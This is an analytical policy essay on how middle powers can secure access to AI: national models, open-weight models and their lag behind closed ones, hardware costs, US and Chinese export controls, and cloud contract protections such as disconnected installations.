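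Publishing a model's weights can have a similar effect. Other companies adapt the model, write tools for it and adjust their chips to run it well. This makes it easier to use than a rival, both for the next company and for students who learn on it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) distinguishes two ways users can become dependent. In vertical lock-in, a country that adopts a model also takes on the cloud services and chips that go with it. For example, Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere on the continent. In horizontal lock-in, companies build so many products on one family of models that switching becomes expensive.

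China has gained the most from this so far. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that a Chinese company could publish a model close to the best American ones, and other Chinese developers followed. The Tony Blair Institute reports that by early 2026 Chinese models accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption and American models for 25 to 30 per cent. That leaves 10 to 25 per cent for all other countries combined.

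The Trump administration responded in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It treated open models as a strategic asset that could spread American technology and increase American soft power, whereas President Biden's officials had concentrated on closed models, safety rules and export controls. It also wanted to export complete packages of chips, models and applications to allies. Both governments now see published weights as a way to bring other countries into their own technical systems, which at least suggests that each takes the other's influence seriously.

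Adoption is still a poor measure of influence. Singapore's SEA-LION team moved from Llama to Gemma and has since released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. If a small state-funded team can change its supplier that often, neither the United States nor China gained much influence over it by supplying a model. Ukraine picked Gemma for its national model, and its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, argues in his foreword to the Tony Blair Institute paper that sovereignty means owning the adaptation. Whether good open models will keep coming is a serious question, and Google could disappoint Ukraine by ending the Gemma series, but Google would then lose influence too.

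Middle powers have tried the same approach on a smaller scale. The United Arab Emirates set up a $300 million foundation to support partnerships around open models and help others adapt Falcon, and Spain planned to use its national model to strengthen ties with Latin America, as Chavez describes. A shared language gives Spain a natural audience, but a Mexican company can download Qwen as easily as a Spanish model and will probably choose whichever works better. Releasing a model openly therefore brings very little influence unless the model is good.

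### Disputed answers

Developers can also exert influence through their models' answers. Chinese law requires chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and those values can remain in a model's weights when others use it. When CAISI, the American testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. A company that builds a product on such a model may pass the narratives on without noticing.

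American models cause resentment too. Yew and colleagues recount that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. The South Korean government holds that no dispute exists, and the answer encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. Yet GPT-4 had described the disagreement fairly. A Korean developer could train a model to give the South Korean government's answer, and a Japanese developer could train one to give Japan's. Whether the Korean model would protect Korean culture or just spread the government's view depends on how far one trusts that government.

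The best-known Taiwanese example is a model meant to handle traditional Chinese text better, which Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, launched as a test version in 2023. Asked for the date of National Day, the model gave China's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of models to make things up, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably contributed. The model was built in Taiwan for Taiwanese users, yet it made the kind of error that a national model was supposed to prevent. People in China write far more Chinese text than people in Taiwan, and a model trained on what is available will reflect that imbalance unless someone collects and checks local material.

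Singapore's government put about $52 million into SEA-LION to cover 11 Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION's developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in existing models, but they built on Llama and Gemma and so took on the American data and safety choices they objected to. Further training can change a model's tone and its answers on topics the team has thought of, but its answers on other topics probably still reflect the original developer's choices.

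### Tests of local knowledge

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether national models know their own countries better. The researchers gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, from sources such as citizenship tests and school and civil-service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not among the major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. Each model answered the whole set five times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

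| Questions about | National model | Its score (%) | GPT-4o's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba's Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | Naver's HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |

Only the Chinese model scored best on the questions for its home country. A Swedish model for the Nordic languages also did much worse on Norwegian questions than GPT-4o, Mistral-123B or Qwen2-72B. This is partly because the Thai and Swedish models are small, with only 8 billion parameters. Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and concluded that developers of national models had often neglected basic safety.

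In the Korean scores, HyperClovaX was 15.9 percentage points behind GPT-4o, but 14.5 points ahead of Mistral-123B and 15.9 ahead of Qwen2-72B, two large foreign models with published weights. Choosing Naver would therefore have reduced accuracy for a Korean ministry that could use OpenAI's service, but increased it by about as much for one that had to run a model on its own machines, if Naver had provided a copy. These models all date from 2024, however, and foreign open-weight models have improved greatly since.

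*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful method and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to test whether models recall local knowledge more easily in the local language than in English. Raw scores cannot show this, because a model may know a fact about Nepal but understand the question poorly in Nepali. The researchers therefore tested about 80 models on two sets of questions, one on general subjects and one on local culture, in English and 13 other languages. Native speakers checked the cultural questions and their translations.

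The researchers then estimated each model's ability, *θ*, and each question's difficulty, *b*, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

Zhang and colleagues measure ability and question difficulty on the same scale, on which a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. For each model, they subtracted its ability in English from its ability in the local language, separately for cultural and general questions. They call the cultural result minus the general result the knowledge gap. In Telugu and Nepali, for example, models were on average 1.22 worse than in English on general questions but only 0.27 worse on cultural ones, so the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95 in favour of the local language. The gap was positive in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language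 that they highlight.

Models had a larger knowledge gap in the language of their home region. Compared with other models, the gap was larger by 0.70 for Chinese models in Chinese, 0.60 for Emirati models in Arabic and 0.30 for French models in French. On this scale, an extra 0.70 would raise a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to 67 per cent. Regional training therefore seems to have a real effect. But the method compares each model with itself in another language, so a large gap would not prove that an Emirati model knows more about the Gulf than GPT-5.4 does. The gap could be large because the model answers well in Arabic or because it answers badly in English.

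General models do have weaknesses in this area. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested factual knowledge of different countries in seven languages, and GPT-4's average accuracy ranged from 67 to 98 per cent depending on the country. It did worse on Mexico, Spain and Russia than on India and China, so a country's having a widely spoken language does not guarantee that a model will be accurate about it. Together, the two comparisons suggest that for most countries good local data matter more than the developer's nationality.

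A government can supply such data without owning a developer. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that governments prepare high-quality national datasets and publish tests for particular sectors. If South Korea released a well-edited archive of its history, OpenAI, Alibaba and LG could all train on it, and Koreans would get better answers from whichever assistant they used. But the archive would not determine what a foreign company's model tells people about Dokdo. A ministry could adapt a foreign open-weight model to give the official answer in its own services, but to reach the wider public it would need a Korean assistant that people chose to use.

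## Open-weight models as a substitute

A Korean ministry can adapt a downloaded model to its own view of Dokdo without a Korean developer, and critics of national developers argue that the same is true of almost everything else a state needs from a model. If anyone can download a near-frontier model, a state can keep a copy on its own machines, train it further on its own documents and run it for as long as the machines last. A foreign government cannot have that copy switched off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), which considers governments that want to stop dangerous models from spreading, likewise says that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them.

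Open-weight models are a serious objection to funding a domestic developer. A country without one can still use the best open-weight model anyone has published, and Mistral claims only to be competitive with that. A domestic developer therefore adds almost nothing in capability. It also adds little in a crisis, since a French ministry's copy of Kimi K3 would keep working after an American order to cut off access, just as its copy of Mistral's Large 4 would. Belgium can also download Large 4 without having funded a French company.

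The objection assumes that a state can run an open-weight model competently and that good new ones will keep appearing. Running one competently is mostly a matter of money and staff. Whether good new ones keep appearing depends on decisions that a handful of companies and the American and Chinese governments are still making.

### What a state has to do

A government's lawyers have to read the licence for any open-weight model, because some licences restrict use. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). NVIDIA describes Kimi K3 as ready for commercial use under a modified MIT licence, but a ministry needs to check the modifications. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, lists Google's Gemma 4 and one of Kimi K3's predecessors as open weights with restricted use.

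Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), so keeping a second copy in another building costs very little. Adapting the model is harder than storing it, because further training needs more memory than running the model does, along with well-chosen examples and someone who can tell whether the result has improved. The ministry then has to serve the model to its staff, patch the software, and test each new version on its own tasks and for hidden flaws.

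Many organisations give up before they get an open model into everyday use. In a survey of software developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Respondents named computing costs (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent) as obstacles more often than inadequate model quality (17 per cent). Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had no reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

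A domestic developer could take over much of this work, but so could domestic companies that have never trained a large model, such as defence contractors and cloud hosts, which are far more numerous. The survey therefore supports paying people to run models more strongly than it supports paying a company to build them.

### Hardware for a model of Kimi K3's size

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for each token, because it selects 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts. This greatly reduces computation but saves hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts and the chips must keep all of them ready. Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in four bits each, so they fit into 1.56 terabytes. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, points out that the more usual eight or sixteen bits would need two or four times as much memory, and that the text the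 model is processing takes up additional memory.

The smallest practical Nvidia machine for running the model is a server with eight B300 chips and about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Older chips have less memory, so the model needs more of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide for a widely used serving program, includes a version that splits the model across 16 chips in two machines. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran the model on 32 H100 chips for $64 an hour, with room for a million tokens of text.

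At that rate, a year of continuous service costs about $560,000 (64 × 8,760 hours). But Hyperstack's figure is a spot price, a discounted rate for spare capacity that a cloud company can usually reclaim at short notice. Such capacity is a poor basis for an emergency service. Moonshot AI also recommends 64 or more chips for regular use, according to Northflank. GMI Cloud rents H100s at $2.00 an hour and the larger H200s at $2.60, so 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year for H100s or $1.5 million for H200s.

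A state that fears a cut-off would want to own the machines, and would also have to pay for power, a building, spare parts and perhaps ten or twenty engineers. Any middle power could afford one installation, even at several times the rental price, but serving a whole civil service would take many.

The models are also growing. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, runs on eight H100s in compressed form, according to GMI Cloud, and three months later its successor needed 32. A ministry that buys only enough chips for this year's model may be unable to run next year's. It could use a smaller model, but in September the best one that fit on a single server was ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, by Mozilla's count, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below.

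### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score, and counted the days since.

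| Model | Weights published | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 in June. Less than six months later, anyone could download an American model of about the same general ability. A ministry willing to use Chinese weights could get a better model by early November.

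The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a stronger open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. An average over several releases is therefore more informative than the lag on any single date. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Since every score is uncertain, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months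 to six.

Both estimates probably understate how far open models lag, because they rely largely on public tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more than others. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On cyber tasks, the lag was six to seven months in October. For planning, a lag of six months is a safer assumption than three.

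How much six months matters depends on the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent jobs on which Anthropic had built its revenue. In professional knowledge work, such as reports and analyses that experts grade, Mozilla cites a lead of 92 Elo points for Fable 5 over Kimi K3. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of *d* points means winning a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the comparisons, so graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 per cent of the time. A ministry using Kimi K3 would notice the difference but could still do most of its work.

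### Why some developers have stopped publishing

Meta did more than any other company to make open weights normal, and most national adaptations started from its Llama models. But it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former British official, reports that Meta did so partly because the model had crossed the company's own safety thresholds. Alibaba has also withheld the weights of some of its larger Qwen models, and Epoch AI's database lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only as a service.

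Neither case amounts to a general retreat from open weights. Tunguz, a technology investor, listed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, among the open releases expected in the summer. Mozilla noted in September that a major American laboratory had just resumed publishing weights, and Amazon released Ergo in December. These companies seem to decide whether to publish weights one model at a time.

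The commercial reasons to stop releasing weights are fairly strong, though. A frontier model costs billions to develop, and a company that gives away the weights lets every cloud host compete with it. Low prices are not guaranteed either, since DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold in August. The most reliable publishers may be companies that earn their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells more chips if many people run models, and Amazon rents out the machines. But Nvidia's largest customers include OpenAI and its rivals, and according to the essay, Nvidia is unlikely to push open models far enough to damage those customers.

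A state that relies on open-weight models today depends mostly on China. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the open-weight option is both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume, and events in Washington and Beijing between July and November supported that conclusion.

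### The dispute in Washington

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the Trump administration argued over whether to act against Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The White House had also considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked both plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

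Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived White House plans to act against Chinese AI developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and on the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Other options included a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting.

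OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would use the government to lock in their lead. The executives argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders against cyberattacks. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that the closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". The letter did not mention China, and Google did not sign it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The signatories said open source had let American engineers build their "institutional sovereignty" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

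Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, told the New York Times that it was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" with the security argument tacked on. That somewhat understates the security argument, since anyone can misuse published weights. But a ban on American companies using Kimi K3 would not have stopped criminals or the Chinese government from using it.

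The administration backed down. Its August AI framework did not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted anyone for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a quieter approach of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences. Anthropic, for example, changed its service to make it harder for outsiders to extract its model's reasoning and train on it.

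Then in November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting some of the access to advanced chips that Chinese companies had been using in data centres outside China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies were clamping down on distillation at the same time. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai may not release GLM-5.5, which had been expected in November, until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot AI's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

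For a middle power, the November rule is more worrying than the July proposals. A ban on American companies would not have applied to a ministry in Ottawa running Kimi K3 on its own machines, although the ministry might have lost an American host. But the United States can make everyone's next-best alternative worse by slowing the Chinese developers themselves, without giving an order to any ally. An open model that starts three months behind the frontier would be nine months behind if its successor arrived after six months, and fifteen months behind if the successor took a year.

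### China's draft export rules

Beijing could restrict the supply too. On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is either prohibited or restricted, meaning that it requires a licence. The restricted group includes models with more than two trillion weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, and Qwen 3.8 both exceed that threshold.

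However, the draft makes special allowances for open models. It exempts technology that is already public and gives new open releases an automatic licence, which a ministry spokesperson promised would come almost as soon as the company applied. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the spokesperson's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for Xinhua, the state news agency. Selling access over the internet would not count as an export, but installing a restricted model on machines abroad would, with an easier procedure if the company runs the machines itself. A foreign defence ministry that wanted an unpublished version of a large Chinese model would therefore face more paperwork than one that downloaded the public version.

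However, the draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It would also restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. If officials applied that clause to general models that are good at finding flaws, it would restrict the models that cyber defenders most want.

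DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the new registration within a week, so the system does not block releases. But it does give the government advance notice of each large release, and the government could stop granting licences automatically. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned in August against reading too much into Xi Jinping's praise of openness in a speech at a Shanghai conference, in which he also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two aims, and the October draft suggests that the government wants to keep both options.

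### Copies already held and releases still to come

None of these measures would reach into a ministry's data centre. They affect the next model.

| Event | The copy a state already runs | The next release |
|---|---|---|
| A developer stops publishing weights | Keeps working | Comes only as a service |
| China refuses licences for open releases | Keeps working | Stops from China, but not from elsewhere |
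| The United States blacklists Chinese developers | Keeps working, unless an American cloud hosts it | Probably still appears |
| The United States cuts Chinese developers' access to chips | Keeps working | Comes later, or is weaker |
| The United States stops selling chips to the state itself | Keeps working until the machines wear out | May need more memory than the state has |

A state can prepare for all five cheaply by downloading every strong open model on the day it is released, including those it does not plan to use. A few dozen would fit on a small rack of disks.

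The stored copy falls further behind the frontier over time. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 27 July. A ministry that installed it then and never replaced it would have been 224 days behind by 3 December. This lag matters little for translation or document search, but it matters a good deal for cyber defence and for companies whose foreign competitors have better tools.

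### The case for training the next model

*Against Comparative Advantage* best states the case against relying on open-weight models. Its writer worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money, and makes the opposite case partly as an exercise. The paper argues that a middle power cannot count on American services, and that developers may stop releasing open weights as costs rise. Even if releases continue, it argues that states will hesitate to use Chinese models in the fields where the best model matters most, and that American open models will lag behind the same companies' paid products.

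Buying access to American models should remain the priority, and a national laboratory should not try to build frontier models. The laboratory would maintain an always-on fallback, give domestic companies a base to build on, and strengthen the country's bargaining position by improving its alternative to American models.

The essay supports this with the history of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank judged that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, because it had little iron ore and Japan's efficient mills were next door. The government built the POSCO works anyway, and by 1981 the bank was calling it the most efficient producer in the world. This is a good reason not to dismiss a project just because the country is weak in the field today. But one success is little evidence of the odds, and POSCO could buy a modern plant and run it for decades because steelmaking, unlike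 foundation models, did not change every few months.

The bargaining argument also depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing strong models. While they do, American sellers already face that competition, and another model of the same quality adds little pressure. The national laboratory is therefore valuable mostly as insurance against the releases stopping, which the November rule has made somewhat more likely.

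In that event, the laboratory would need people experienced in training such models more than it would need a vast number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an H100, the 3,800 chips that Mistral used for Large 4 could do that in about 44 days. This estimate excludes failed runs, experiments and the later stages of training. Still, several middle powers have or could rent that many chips, but far fewer have a team that has carried out such a run, and a government could not assemble one in the weeks after the last open release.

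### Whether adapting foreign weights keeps the skill alive

Many national models, including Taiwan's TAIDE and the later versions of Singapore's SEA-LION, were built on other developers' models. HUMAIN's Arabic models are based on Meta's Llama 2, according to the essay. A state could safely rely on foreign weights if the teams behind these models could train a good model from scratch when necessary.

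A team that adapts an open-weight model mostly learns about post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. It learns much less about pre-training, in which developers collect and filter trillions of words, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, recover from breakdowns and decide what to do when the error stops falling.

Post-training has become much more valuable. noze reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3, the model that could carry out complete cyberattacks unaided, on the same base as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training. Companies also benefit from it. Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot AI model, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. A team skilled at post-training could keep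 improving the last open model for some time after new releases stopped. But Z.ai had trained its base model itself and had full knowledge of the data, which HUMAIN lacked for Llama 2.

Published weights do not show how to train another model. An engineer can adapt Qwen, for example, without learning which texts Alibaba excluded from the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

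Singapore's team has probably lost some practice in pre-training since it switched to foreign weights. South Korea's Upstage, by contrast, made its 2023 SOLAR model by enlarging a Mistral model and training it further, then about two years later trained Solar Open from scratch for the state contest. Starting with adaptation evidently didn't prevent Upstage from training its own model, but the contest required it to do so and the government lent it the chips. HUMAIN and TAIDE have no comparable pressure or support.

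Switzerland has found a cheaper way to keep up its skill in training models. A public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Engineers in other countries can study the whole process and repeat it at a smaller scale. A state that uses Kimi or Qwen for daily work could pay a university group or a small company to train a modest model from scratch every year or two, which would test whether its people still know how to do it.

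## Cloud contracts and negotiated access as a substitute

A stored copy of Kimi K3 can keep a ministry working, but open-weight models trail the best closed models by about six months. A government that wants Claude, GPT or Gemini has to buy access, which American companies now sell in several forms meant to ease fears of dependence. Yew and colleagues worry that companies selling "sovereign" clouds and models may define sovereignty on their own terms. A buyer can guard against that by asking where the weights are, whose law applies and what would happen if the supplier's government objected.

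| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Whose law applies | If the supplier's government objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service contract | The developer or its cloud host | The supplier's, plus local data law | Service can stop the same day |
| Local cloud run by an American company | The company, on machines in the region | Both countries' | The company may sue, but would probably have to obey in the meantime |
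| Local cloud run by a domestic partner | The partner, if the developer agrees to place them there | Local law for the operator, though US export law may still cover the technology | Installed software may keep running, but updates and support stop |
| Disconnected installation | A sealed machine on the buyer's premises | Local law for the buyer, US law for the supplier | The model may keep running, but new versions stop |
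| National programme, such as OpenAI for Countries | The developer, sometimes on machines in the buyer's country | The supplier's, plus local law and the terms of the agreement | Much the same as with an ordinary contract |

### The CLOUD Act

European buyers worry a great deal about the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. Microsoft had disputed that American investigators could use a warrant under an older law to get data stored abroad. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The new section, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. If a ministry moves its files from Virginia to Frankfurt,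 they are therefore still subject to the law as long as the same American company controls them.

Under the act, investigators can read the content of messages only with a warrant from an American court, based on probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. Intelligence agencies collect data under other laws, which a buyer has to consider separately.

Georgetown Law points out that the act does not define "possession, custody, or control". This matters for clouds such as S3NS, where Thales runs the machines and Google supplies the software. If Google's engineers could access a customer's data, an American court might decide that Google controls it. Meinhardt and colleagues consider partner-run clouds effective protection against requests under the act, but the protection depends on how strictly the partner limits the supplier's access.

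The act can also apply to non-American suppliers. Global Data Review (2019) explains that investigators can serve a European provider's American subsidiary, which may have to hand over any of its parent's data that it controls. A national developer that opens an American office should therefore prevent that office from accessing its domestic customers' files.

Encryption offers some protection. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so a warrant served on Microsoft would produce unreadable files. This works better for storage than for AI, because a model needs readable text to answer a question. Confidential computing partly solves this problem by decrypting the text only inside a protected part of the chip. Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* describes how the technique hides the customer's prompts from outsiders and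 the developer's model from the customer.

### Orders to stop a service

The CLOUD Act governs the disclosure of data and does not authorise anyone to cut a customer off, so in Farrell and Newman's terms it creates a panopticon rather than a chokepoint. Cut-offs come through export controls, as in June 2026, or sanctions. HFS Research, a consultancy, recounts that after the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, Microsoft could not guarantee the court continued service, and that no clause in their contract let either side contest this. Encrypting all the data it stores with an American company would not protect a government from this risk.

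Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take the promise as an admission that the companies' sovereign products remain subject to American jurisdiction. The promise has some value against an order that lasts for years, but a company facing criminal penalties, as Anthropic was in June, will usually obey first and sue afterwards.

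AWS has also built a European cloud that is physically separate from the rest of its network and staffed by EU residents. AWS still owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection narrower than that of clouds run by local partners. One of those is Bleu, where the French companies Orange and Capgemini run Microsoft's software. If the US government banned support for Bleu, its staff could keep the system running until missing security updates made it unsafe. But they could offer a frontier model only if a developer had already put one there. An order like the June one would also forbid the developer from giving foreigners access, regardless of who ran the machines.

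Hosting everything in one country also creates a risk. HFS Research reports that when a strike hit AWS's data centres in Bahrain in March 2026, customers whose data had to stay in that region could not switch to another. A government that insists on local hosting therefore needs at least two local sites, or an ally that has agreed to take over hosting in an emergency.

### Gemini on a sealed server

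A disconnected installation gives the buyer the most protection against an order. Google offers one that runs on hardware it supplies, according to Sambi's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Buyers of on-premises Gemini include three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, SC Media reports. Singapore has therefore bought a closed American model as well as adapting open-weight ones. Microsoft added disconnected operation and local AI tools to its own range in October 2026, but Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) distinguishes controlling such a system from being independent of its supplier.

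The cloud company Cirrascale sells a smaller version, a single Dell server with eight Nvidia chips that can run Gemini without a connection to Google. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) quotes Cirrascale's chief executive as saying the server runs the full model. The customer can own the server but cannot copy or inspect the weights, which stay in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer connects briefly to Google over a private line or swaps the server for another.

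These protections are meant to prevent theft, but they also limit what the buyer could do in a dispute. A ministry with Kimi K3 on a disk can reload it after a power cut, but one that needed Google's help to reload Gemini could lose the model in the first power failure after an American order. Before a ministry relies on the Gemini server for anything essential, it should therefore get a contractual right to restart the model without Google's help, and test that it can. Even then, it could not retrain the model or move it to other machines.

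### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI for Countries offers governments local versions of ChatGPT, help with schools and, in some places, data centres. Of the 18 projects that Meinhardt and colleagues counted, about half involve Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six cover only education. Governments can have the models adapted to their languages and public services, but OpenAI keeps the weights. A data centre full of Nvidia chips in the buyer's country would still be useful if OpenAI left, provided the buyer had the right to run another model on it.

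Commercial changes, as well as political ones, can upset these plans. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has begun to distance itself from large projects in Britain and Norway, perhaps to save money before going public. OpenAI runs the programme in coordination with the American government, which might make officials more reluctant to interrupt it but also gives them more say over who gets what. consensusdrift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports* describes a similar package of "sovereign compute" and models that OpenAI has proposed for Washington's AI export programme.

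### The case for buying

The Tony Blair Institute argued in January 2026, five months before the order to Anthropic, that failing to use the best AI is itself one of the greatest threats to a country's sovereignty. It wants most governments to pay for domestic capacity to run models rather than train them, and to sign multi-year agreements with leading developers. These agreements would fix prices, reserve computing for priority sectors, and include rights to audit and emergency access. Neighbouring countries could negotiate together for better terms.

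The institute also recommends "non-interruption clauses", but these would bind the company, not its government. Anthropic could not have honoured one on 12 June without breaking American law. A stronger clause would require the developer to install a working copy of the model in the buyer's country at the start of the contract. Waiting would be risky because an order that banned access would probably ban delivery too.

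Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, also argues that middle powers should import frontier AI, and matches the remedy to the risk:

- If a supplier raises its prices or offers a worse product, the buyer needs to be able to switch. It should own the software that connects models to its records, so that it can replace one model with another.
- If a supplier rations access because it needs its chips for training or for customers at home, the buyer needs capacity in several places, including some of its own.
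- If a supplier stops service altogether, nothing protects the buyer fully. Leicht suggests secure domestic installations for national security, and a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback for European allies.

Leicht writes that a country cannot stockpile AI capability. That is true of computing power, because unused chip time is lost, but a reserve of open-weight models would cover part of the last risk.

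Leicht worries more about national developers that do moderately well than about ones that fail quickly. A minister who has put several hundred million into one will be tempted to wait another year for results and to make hospitals and ministries use its models in the meantime. Leicht jokes about French civil servants struggling with a domestic substitute for Zoom before giving up and phoning each other. Even an affordable subsidy can do harm if it comes with an obligation to use a worse model. The United States Studies Centre, writing about Australia, adds that if many governments fund their own models, there may be too many of them, and taxpayers may have to keep the developers in business.

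Buying from several companies would have solved most of the problem in June, but it would not help against an order to all American developers. A buyer worried about US government intervention needs at least one supplier outside American jurisdiction, or its own copy of an open-weight model.

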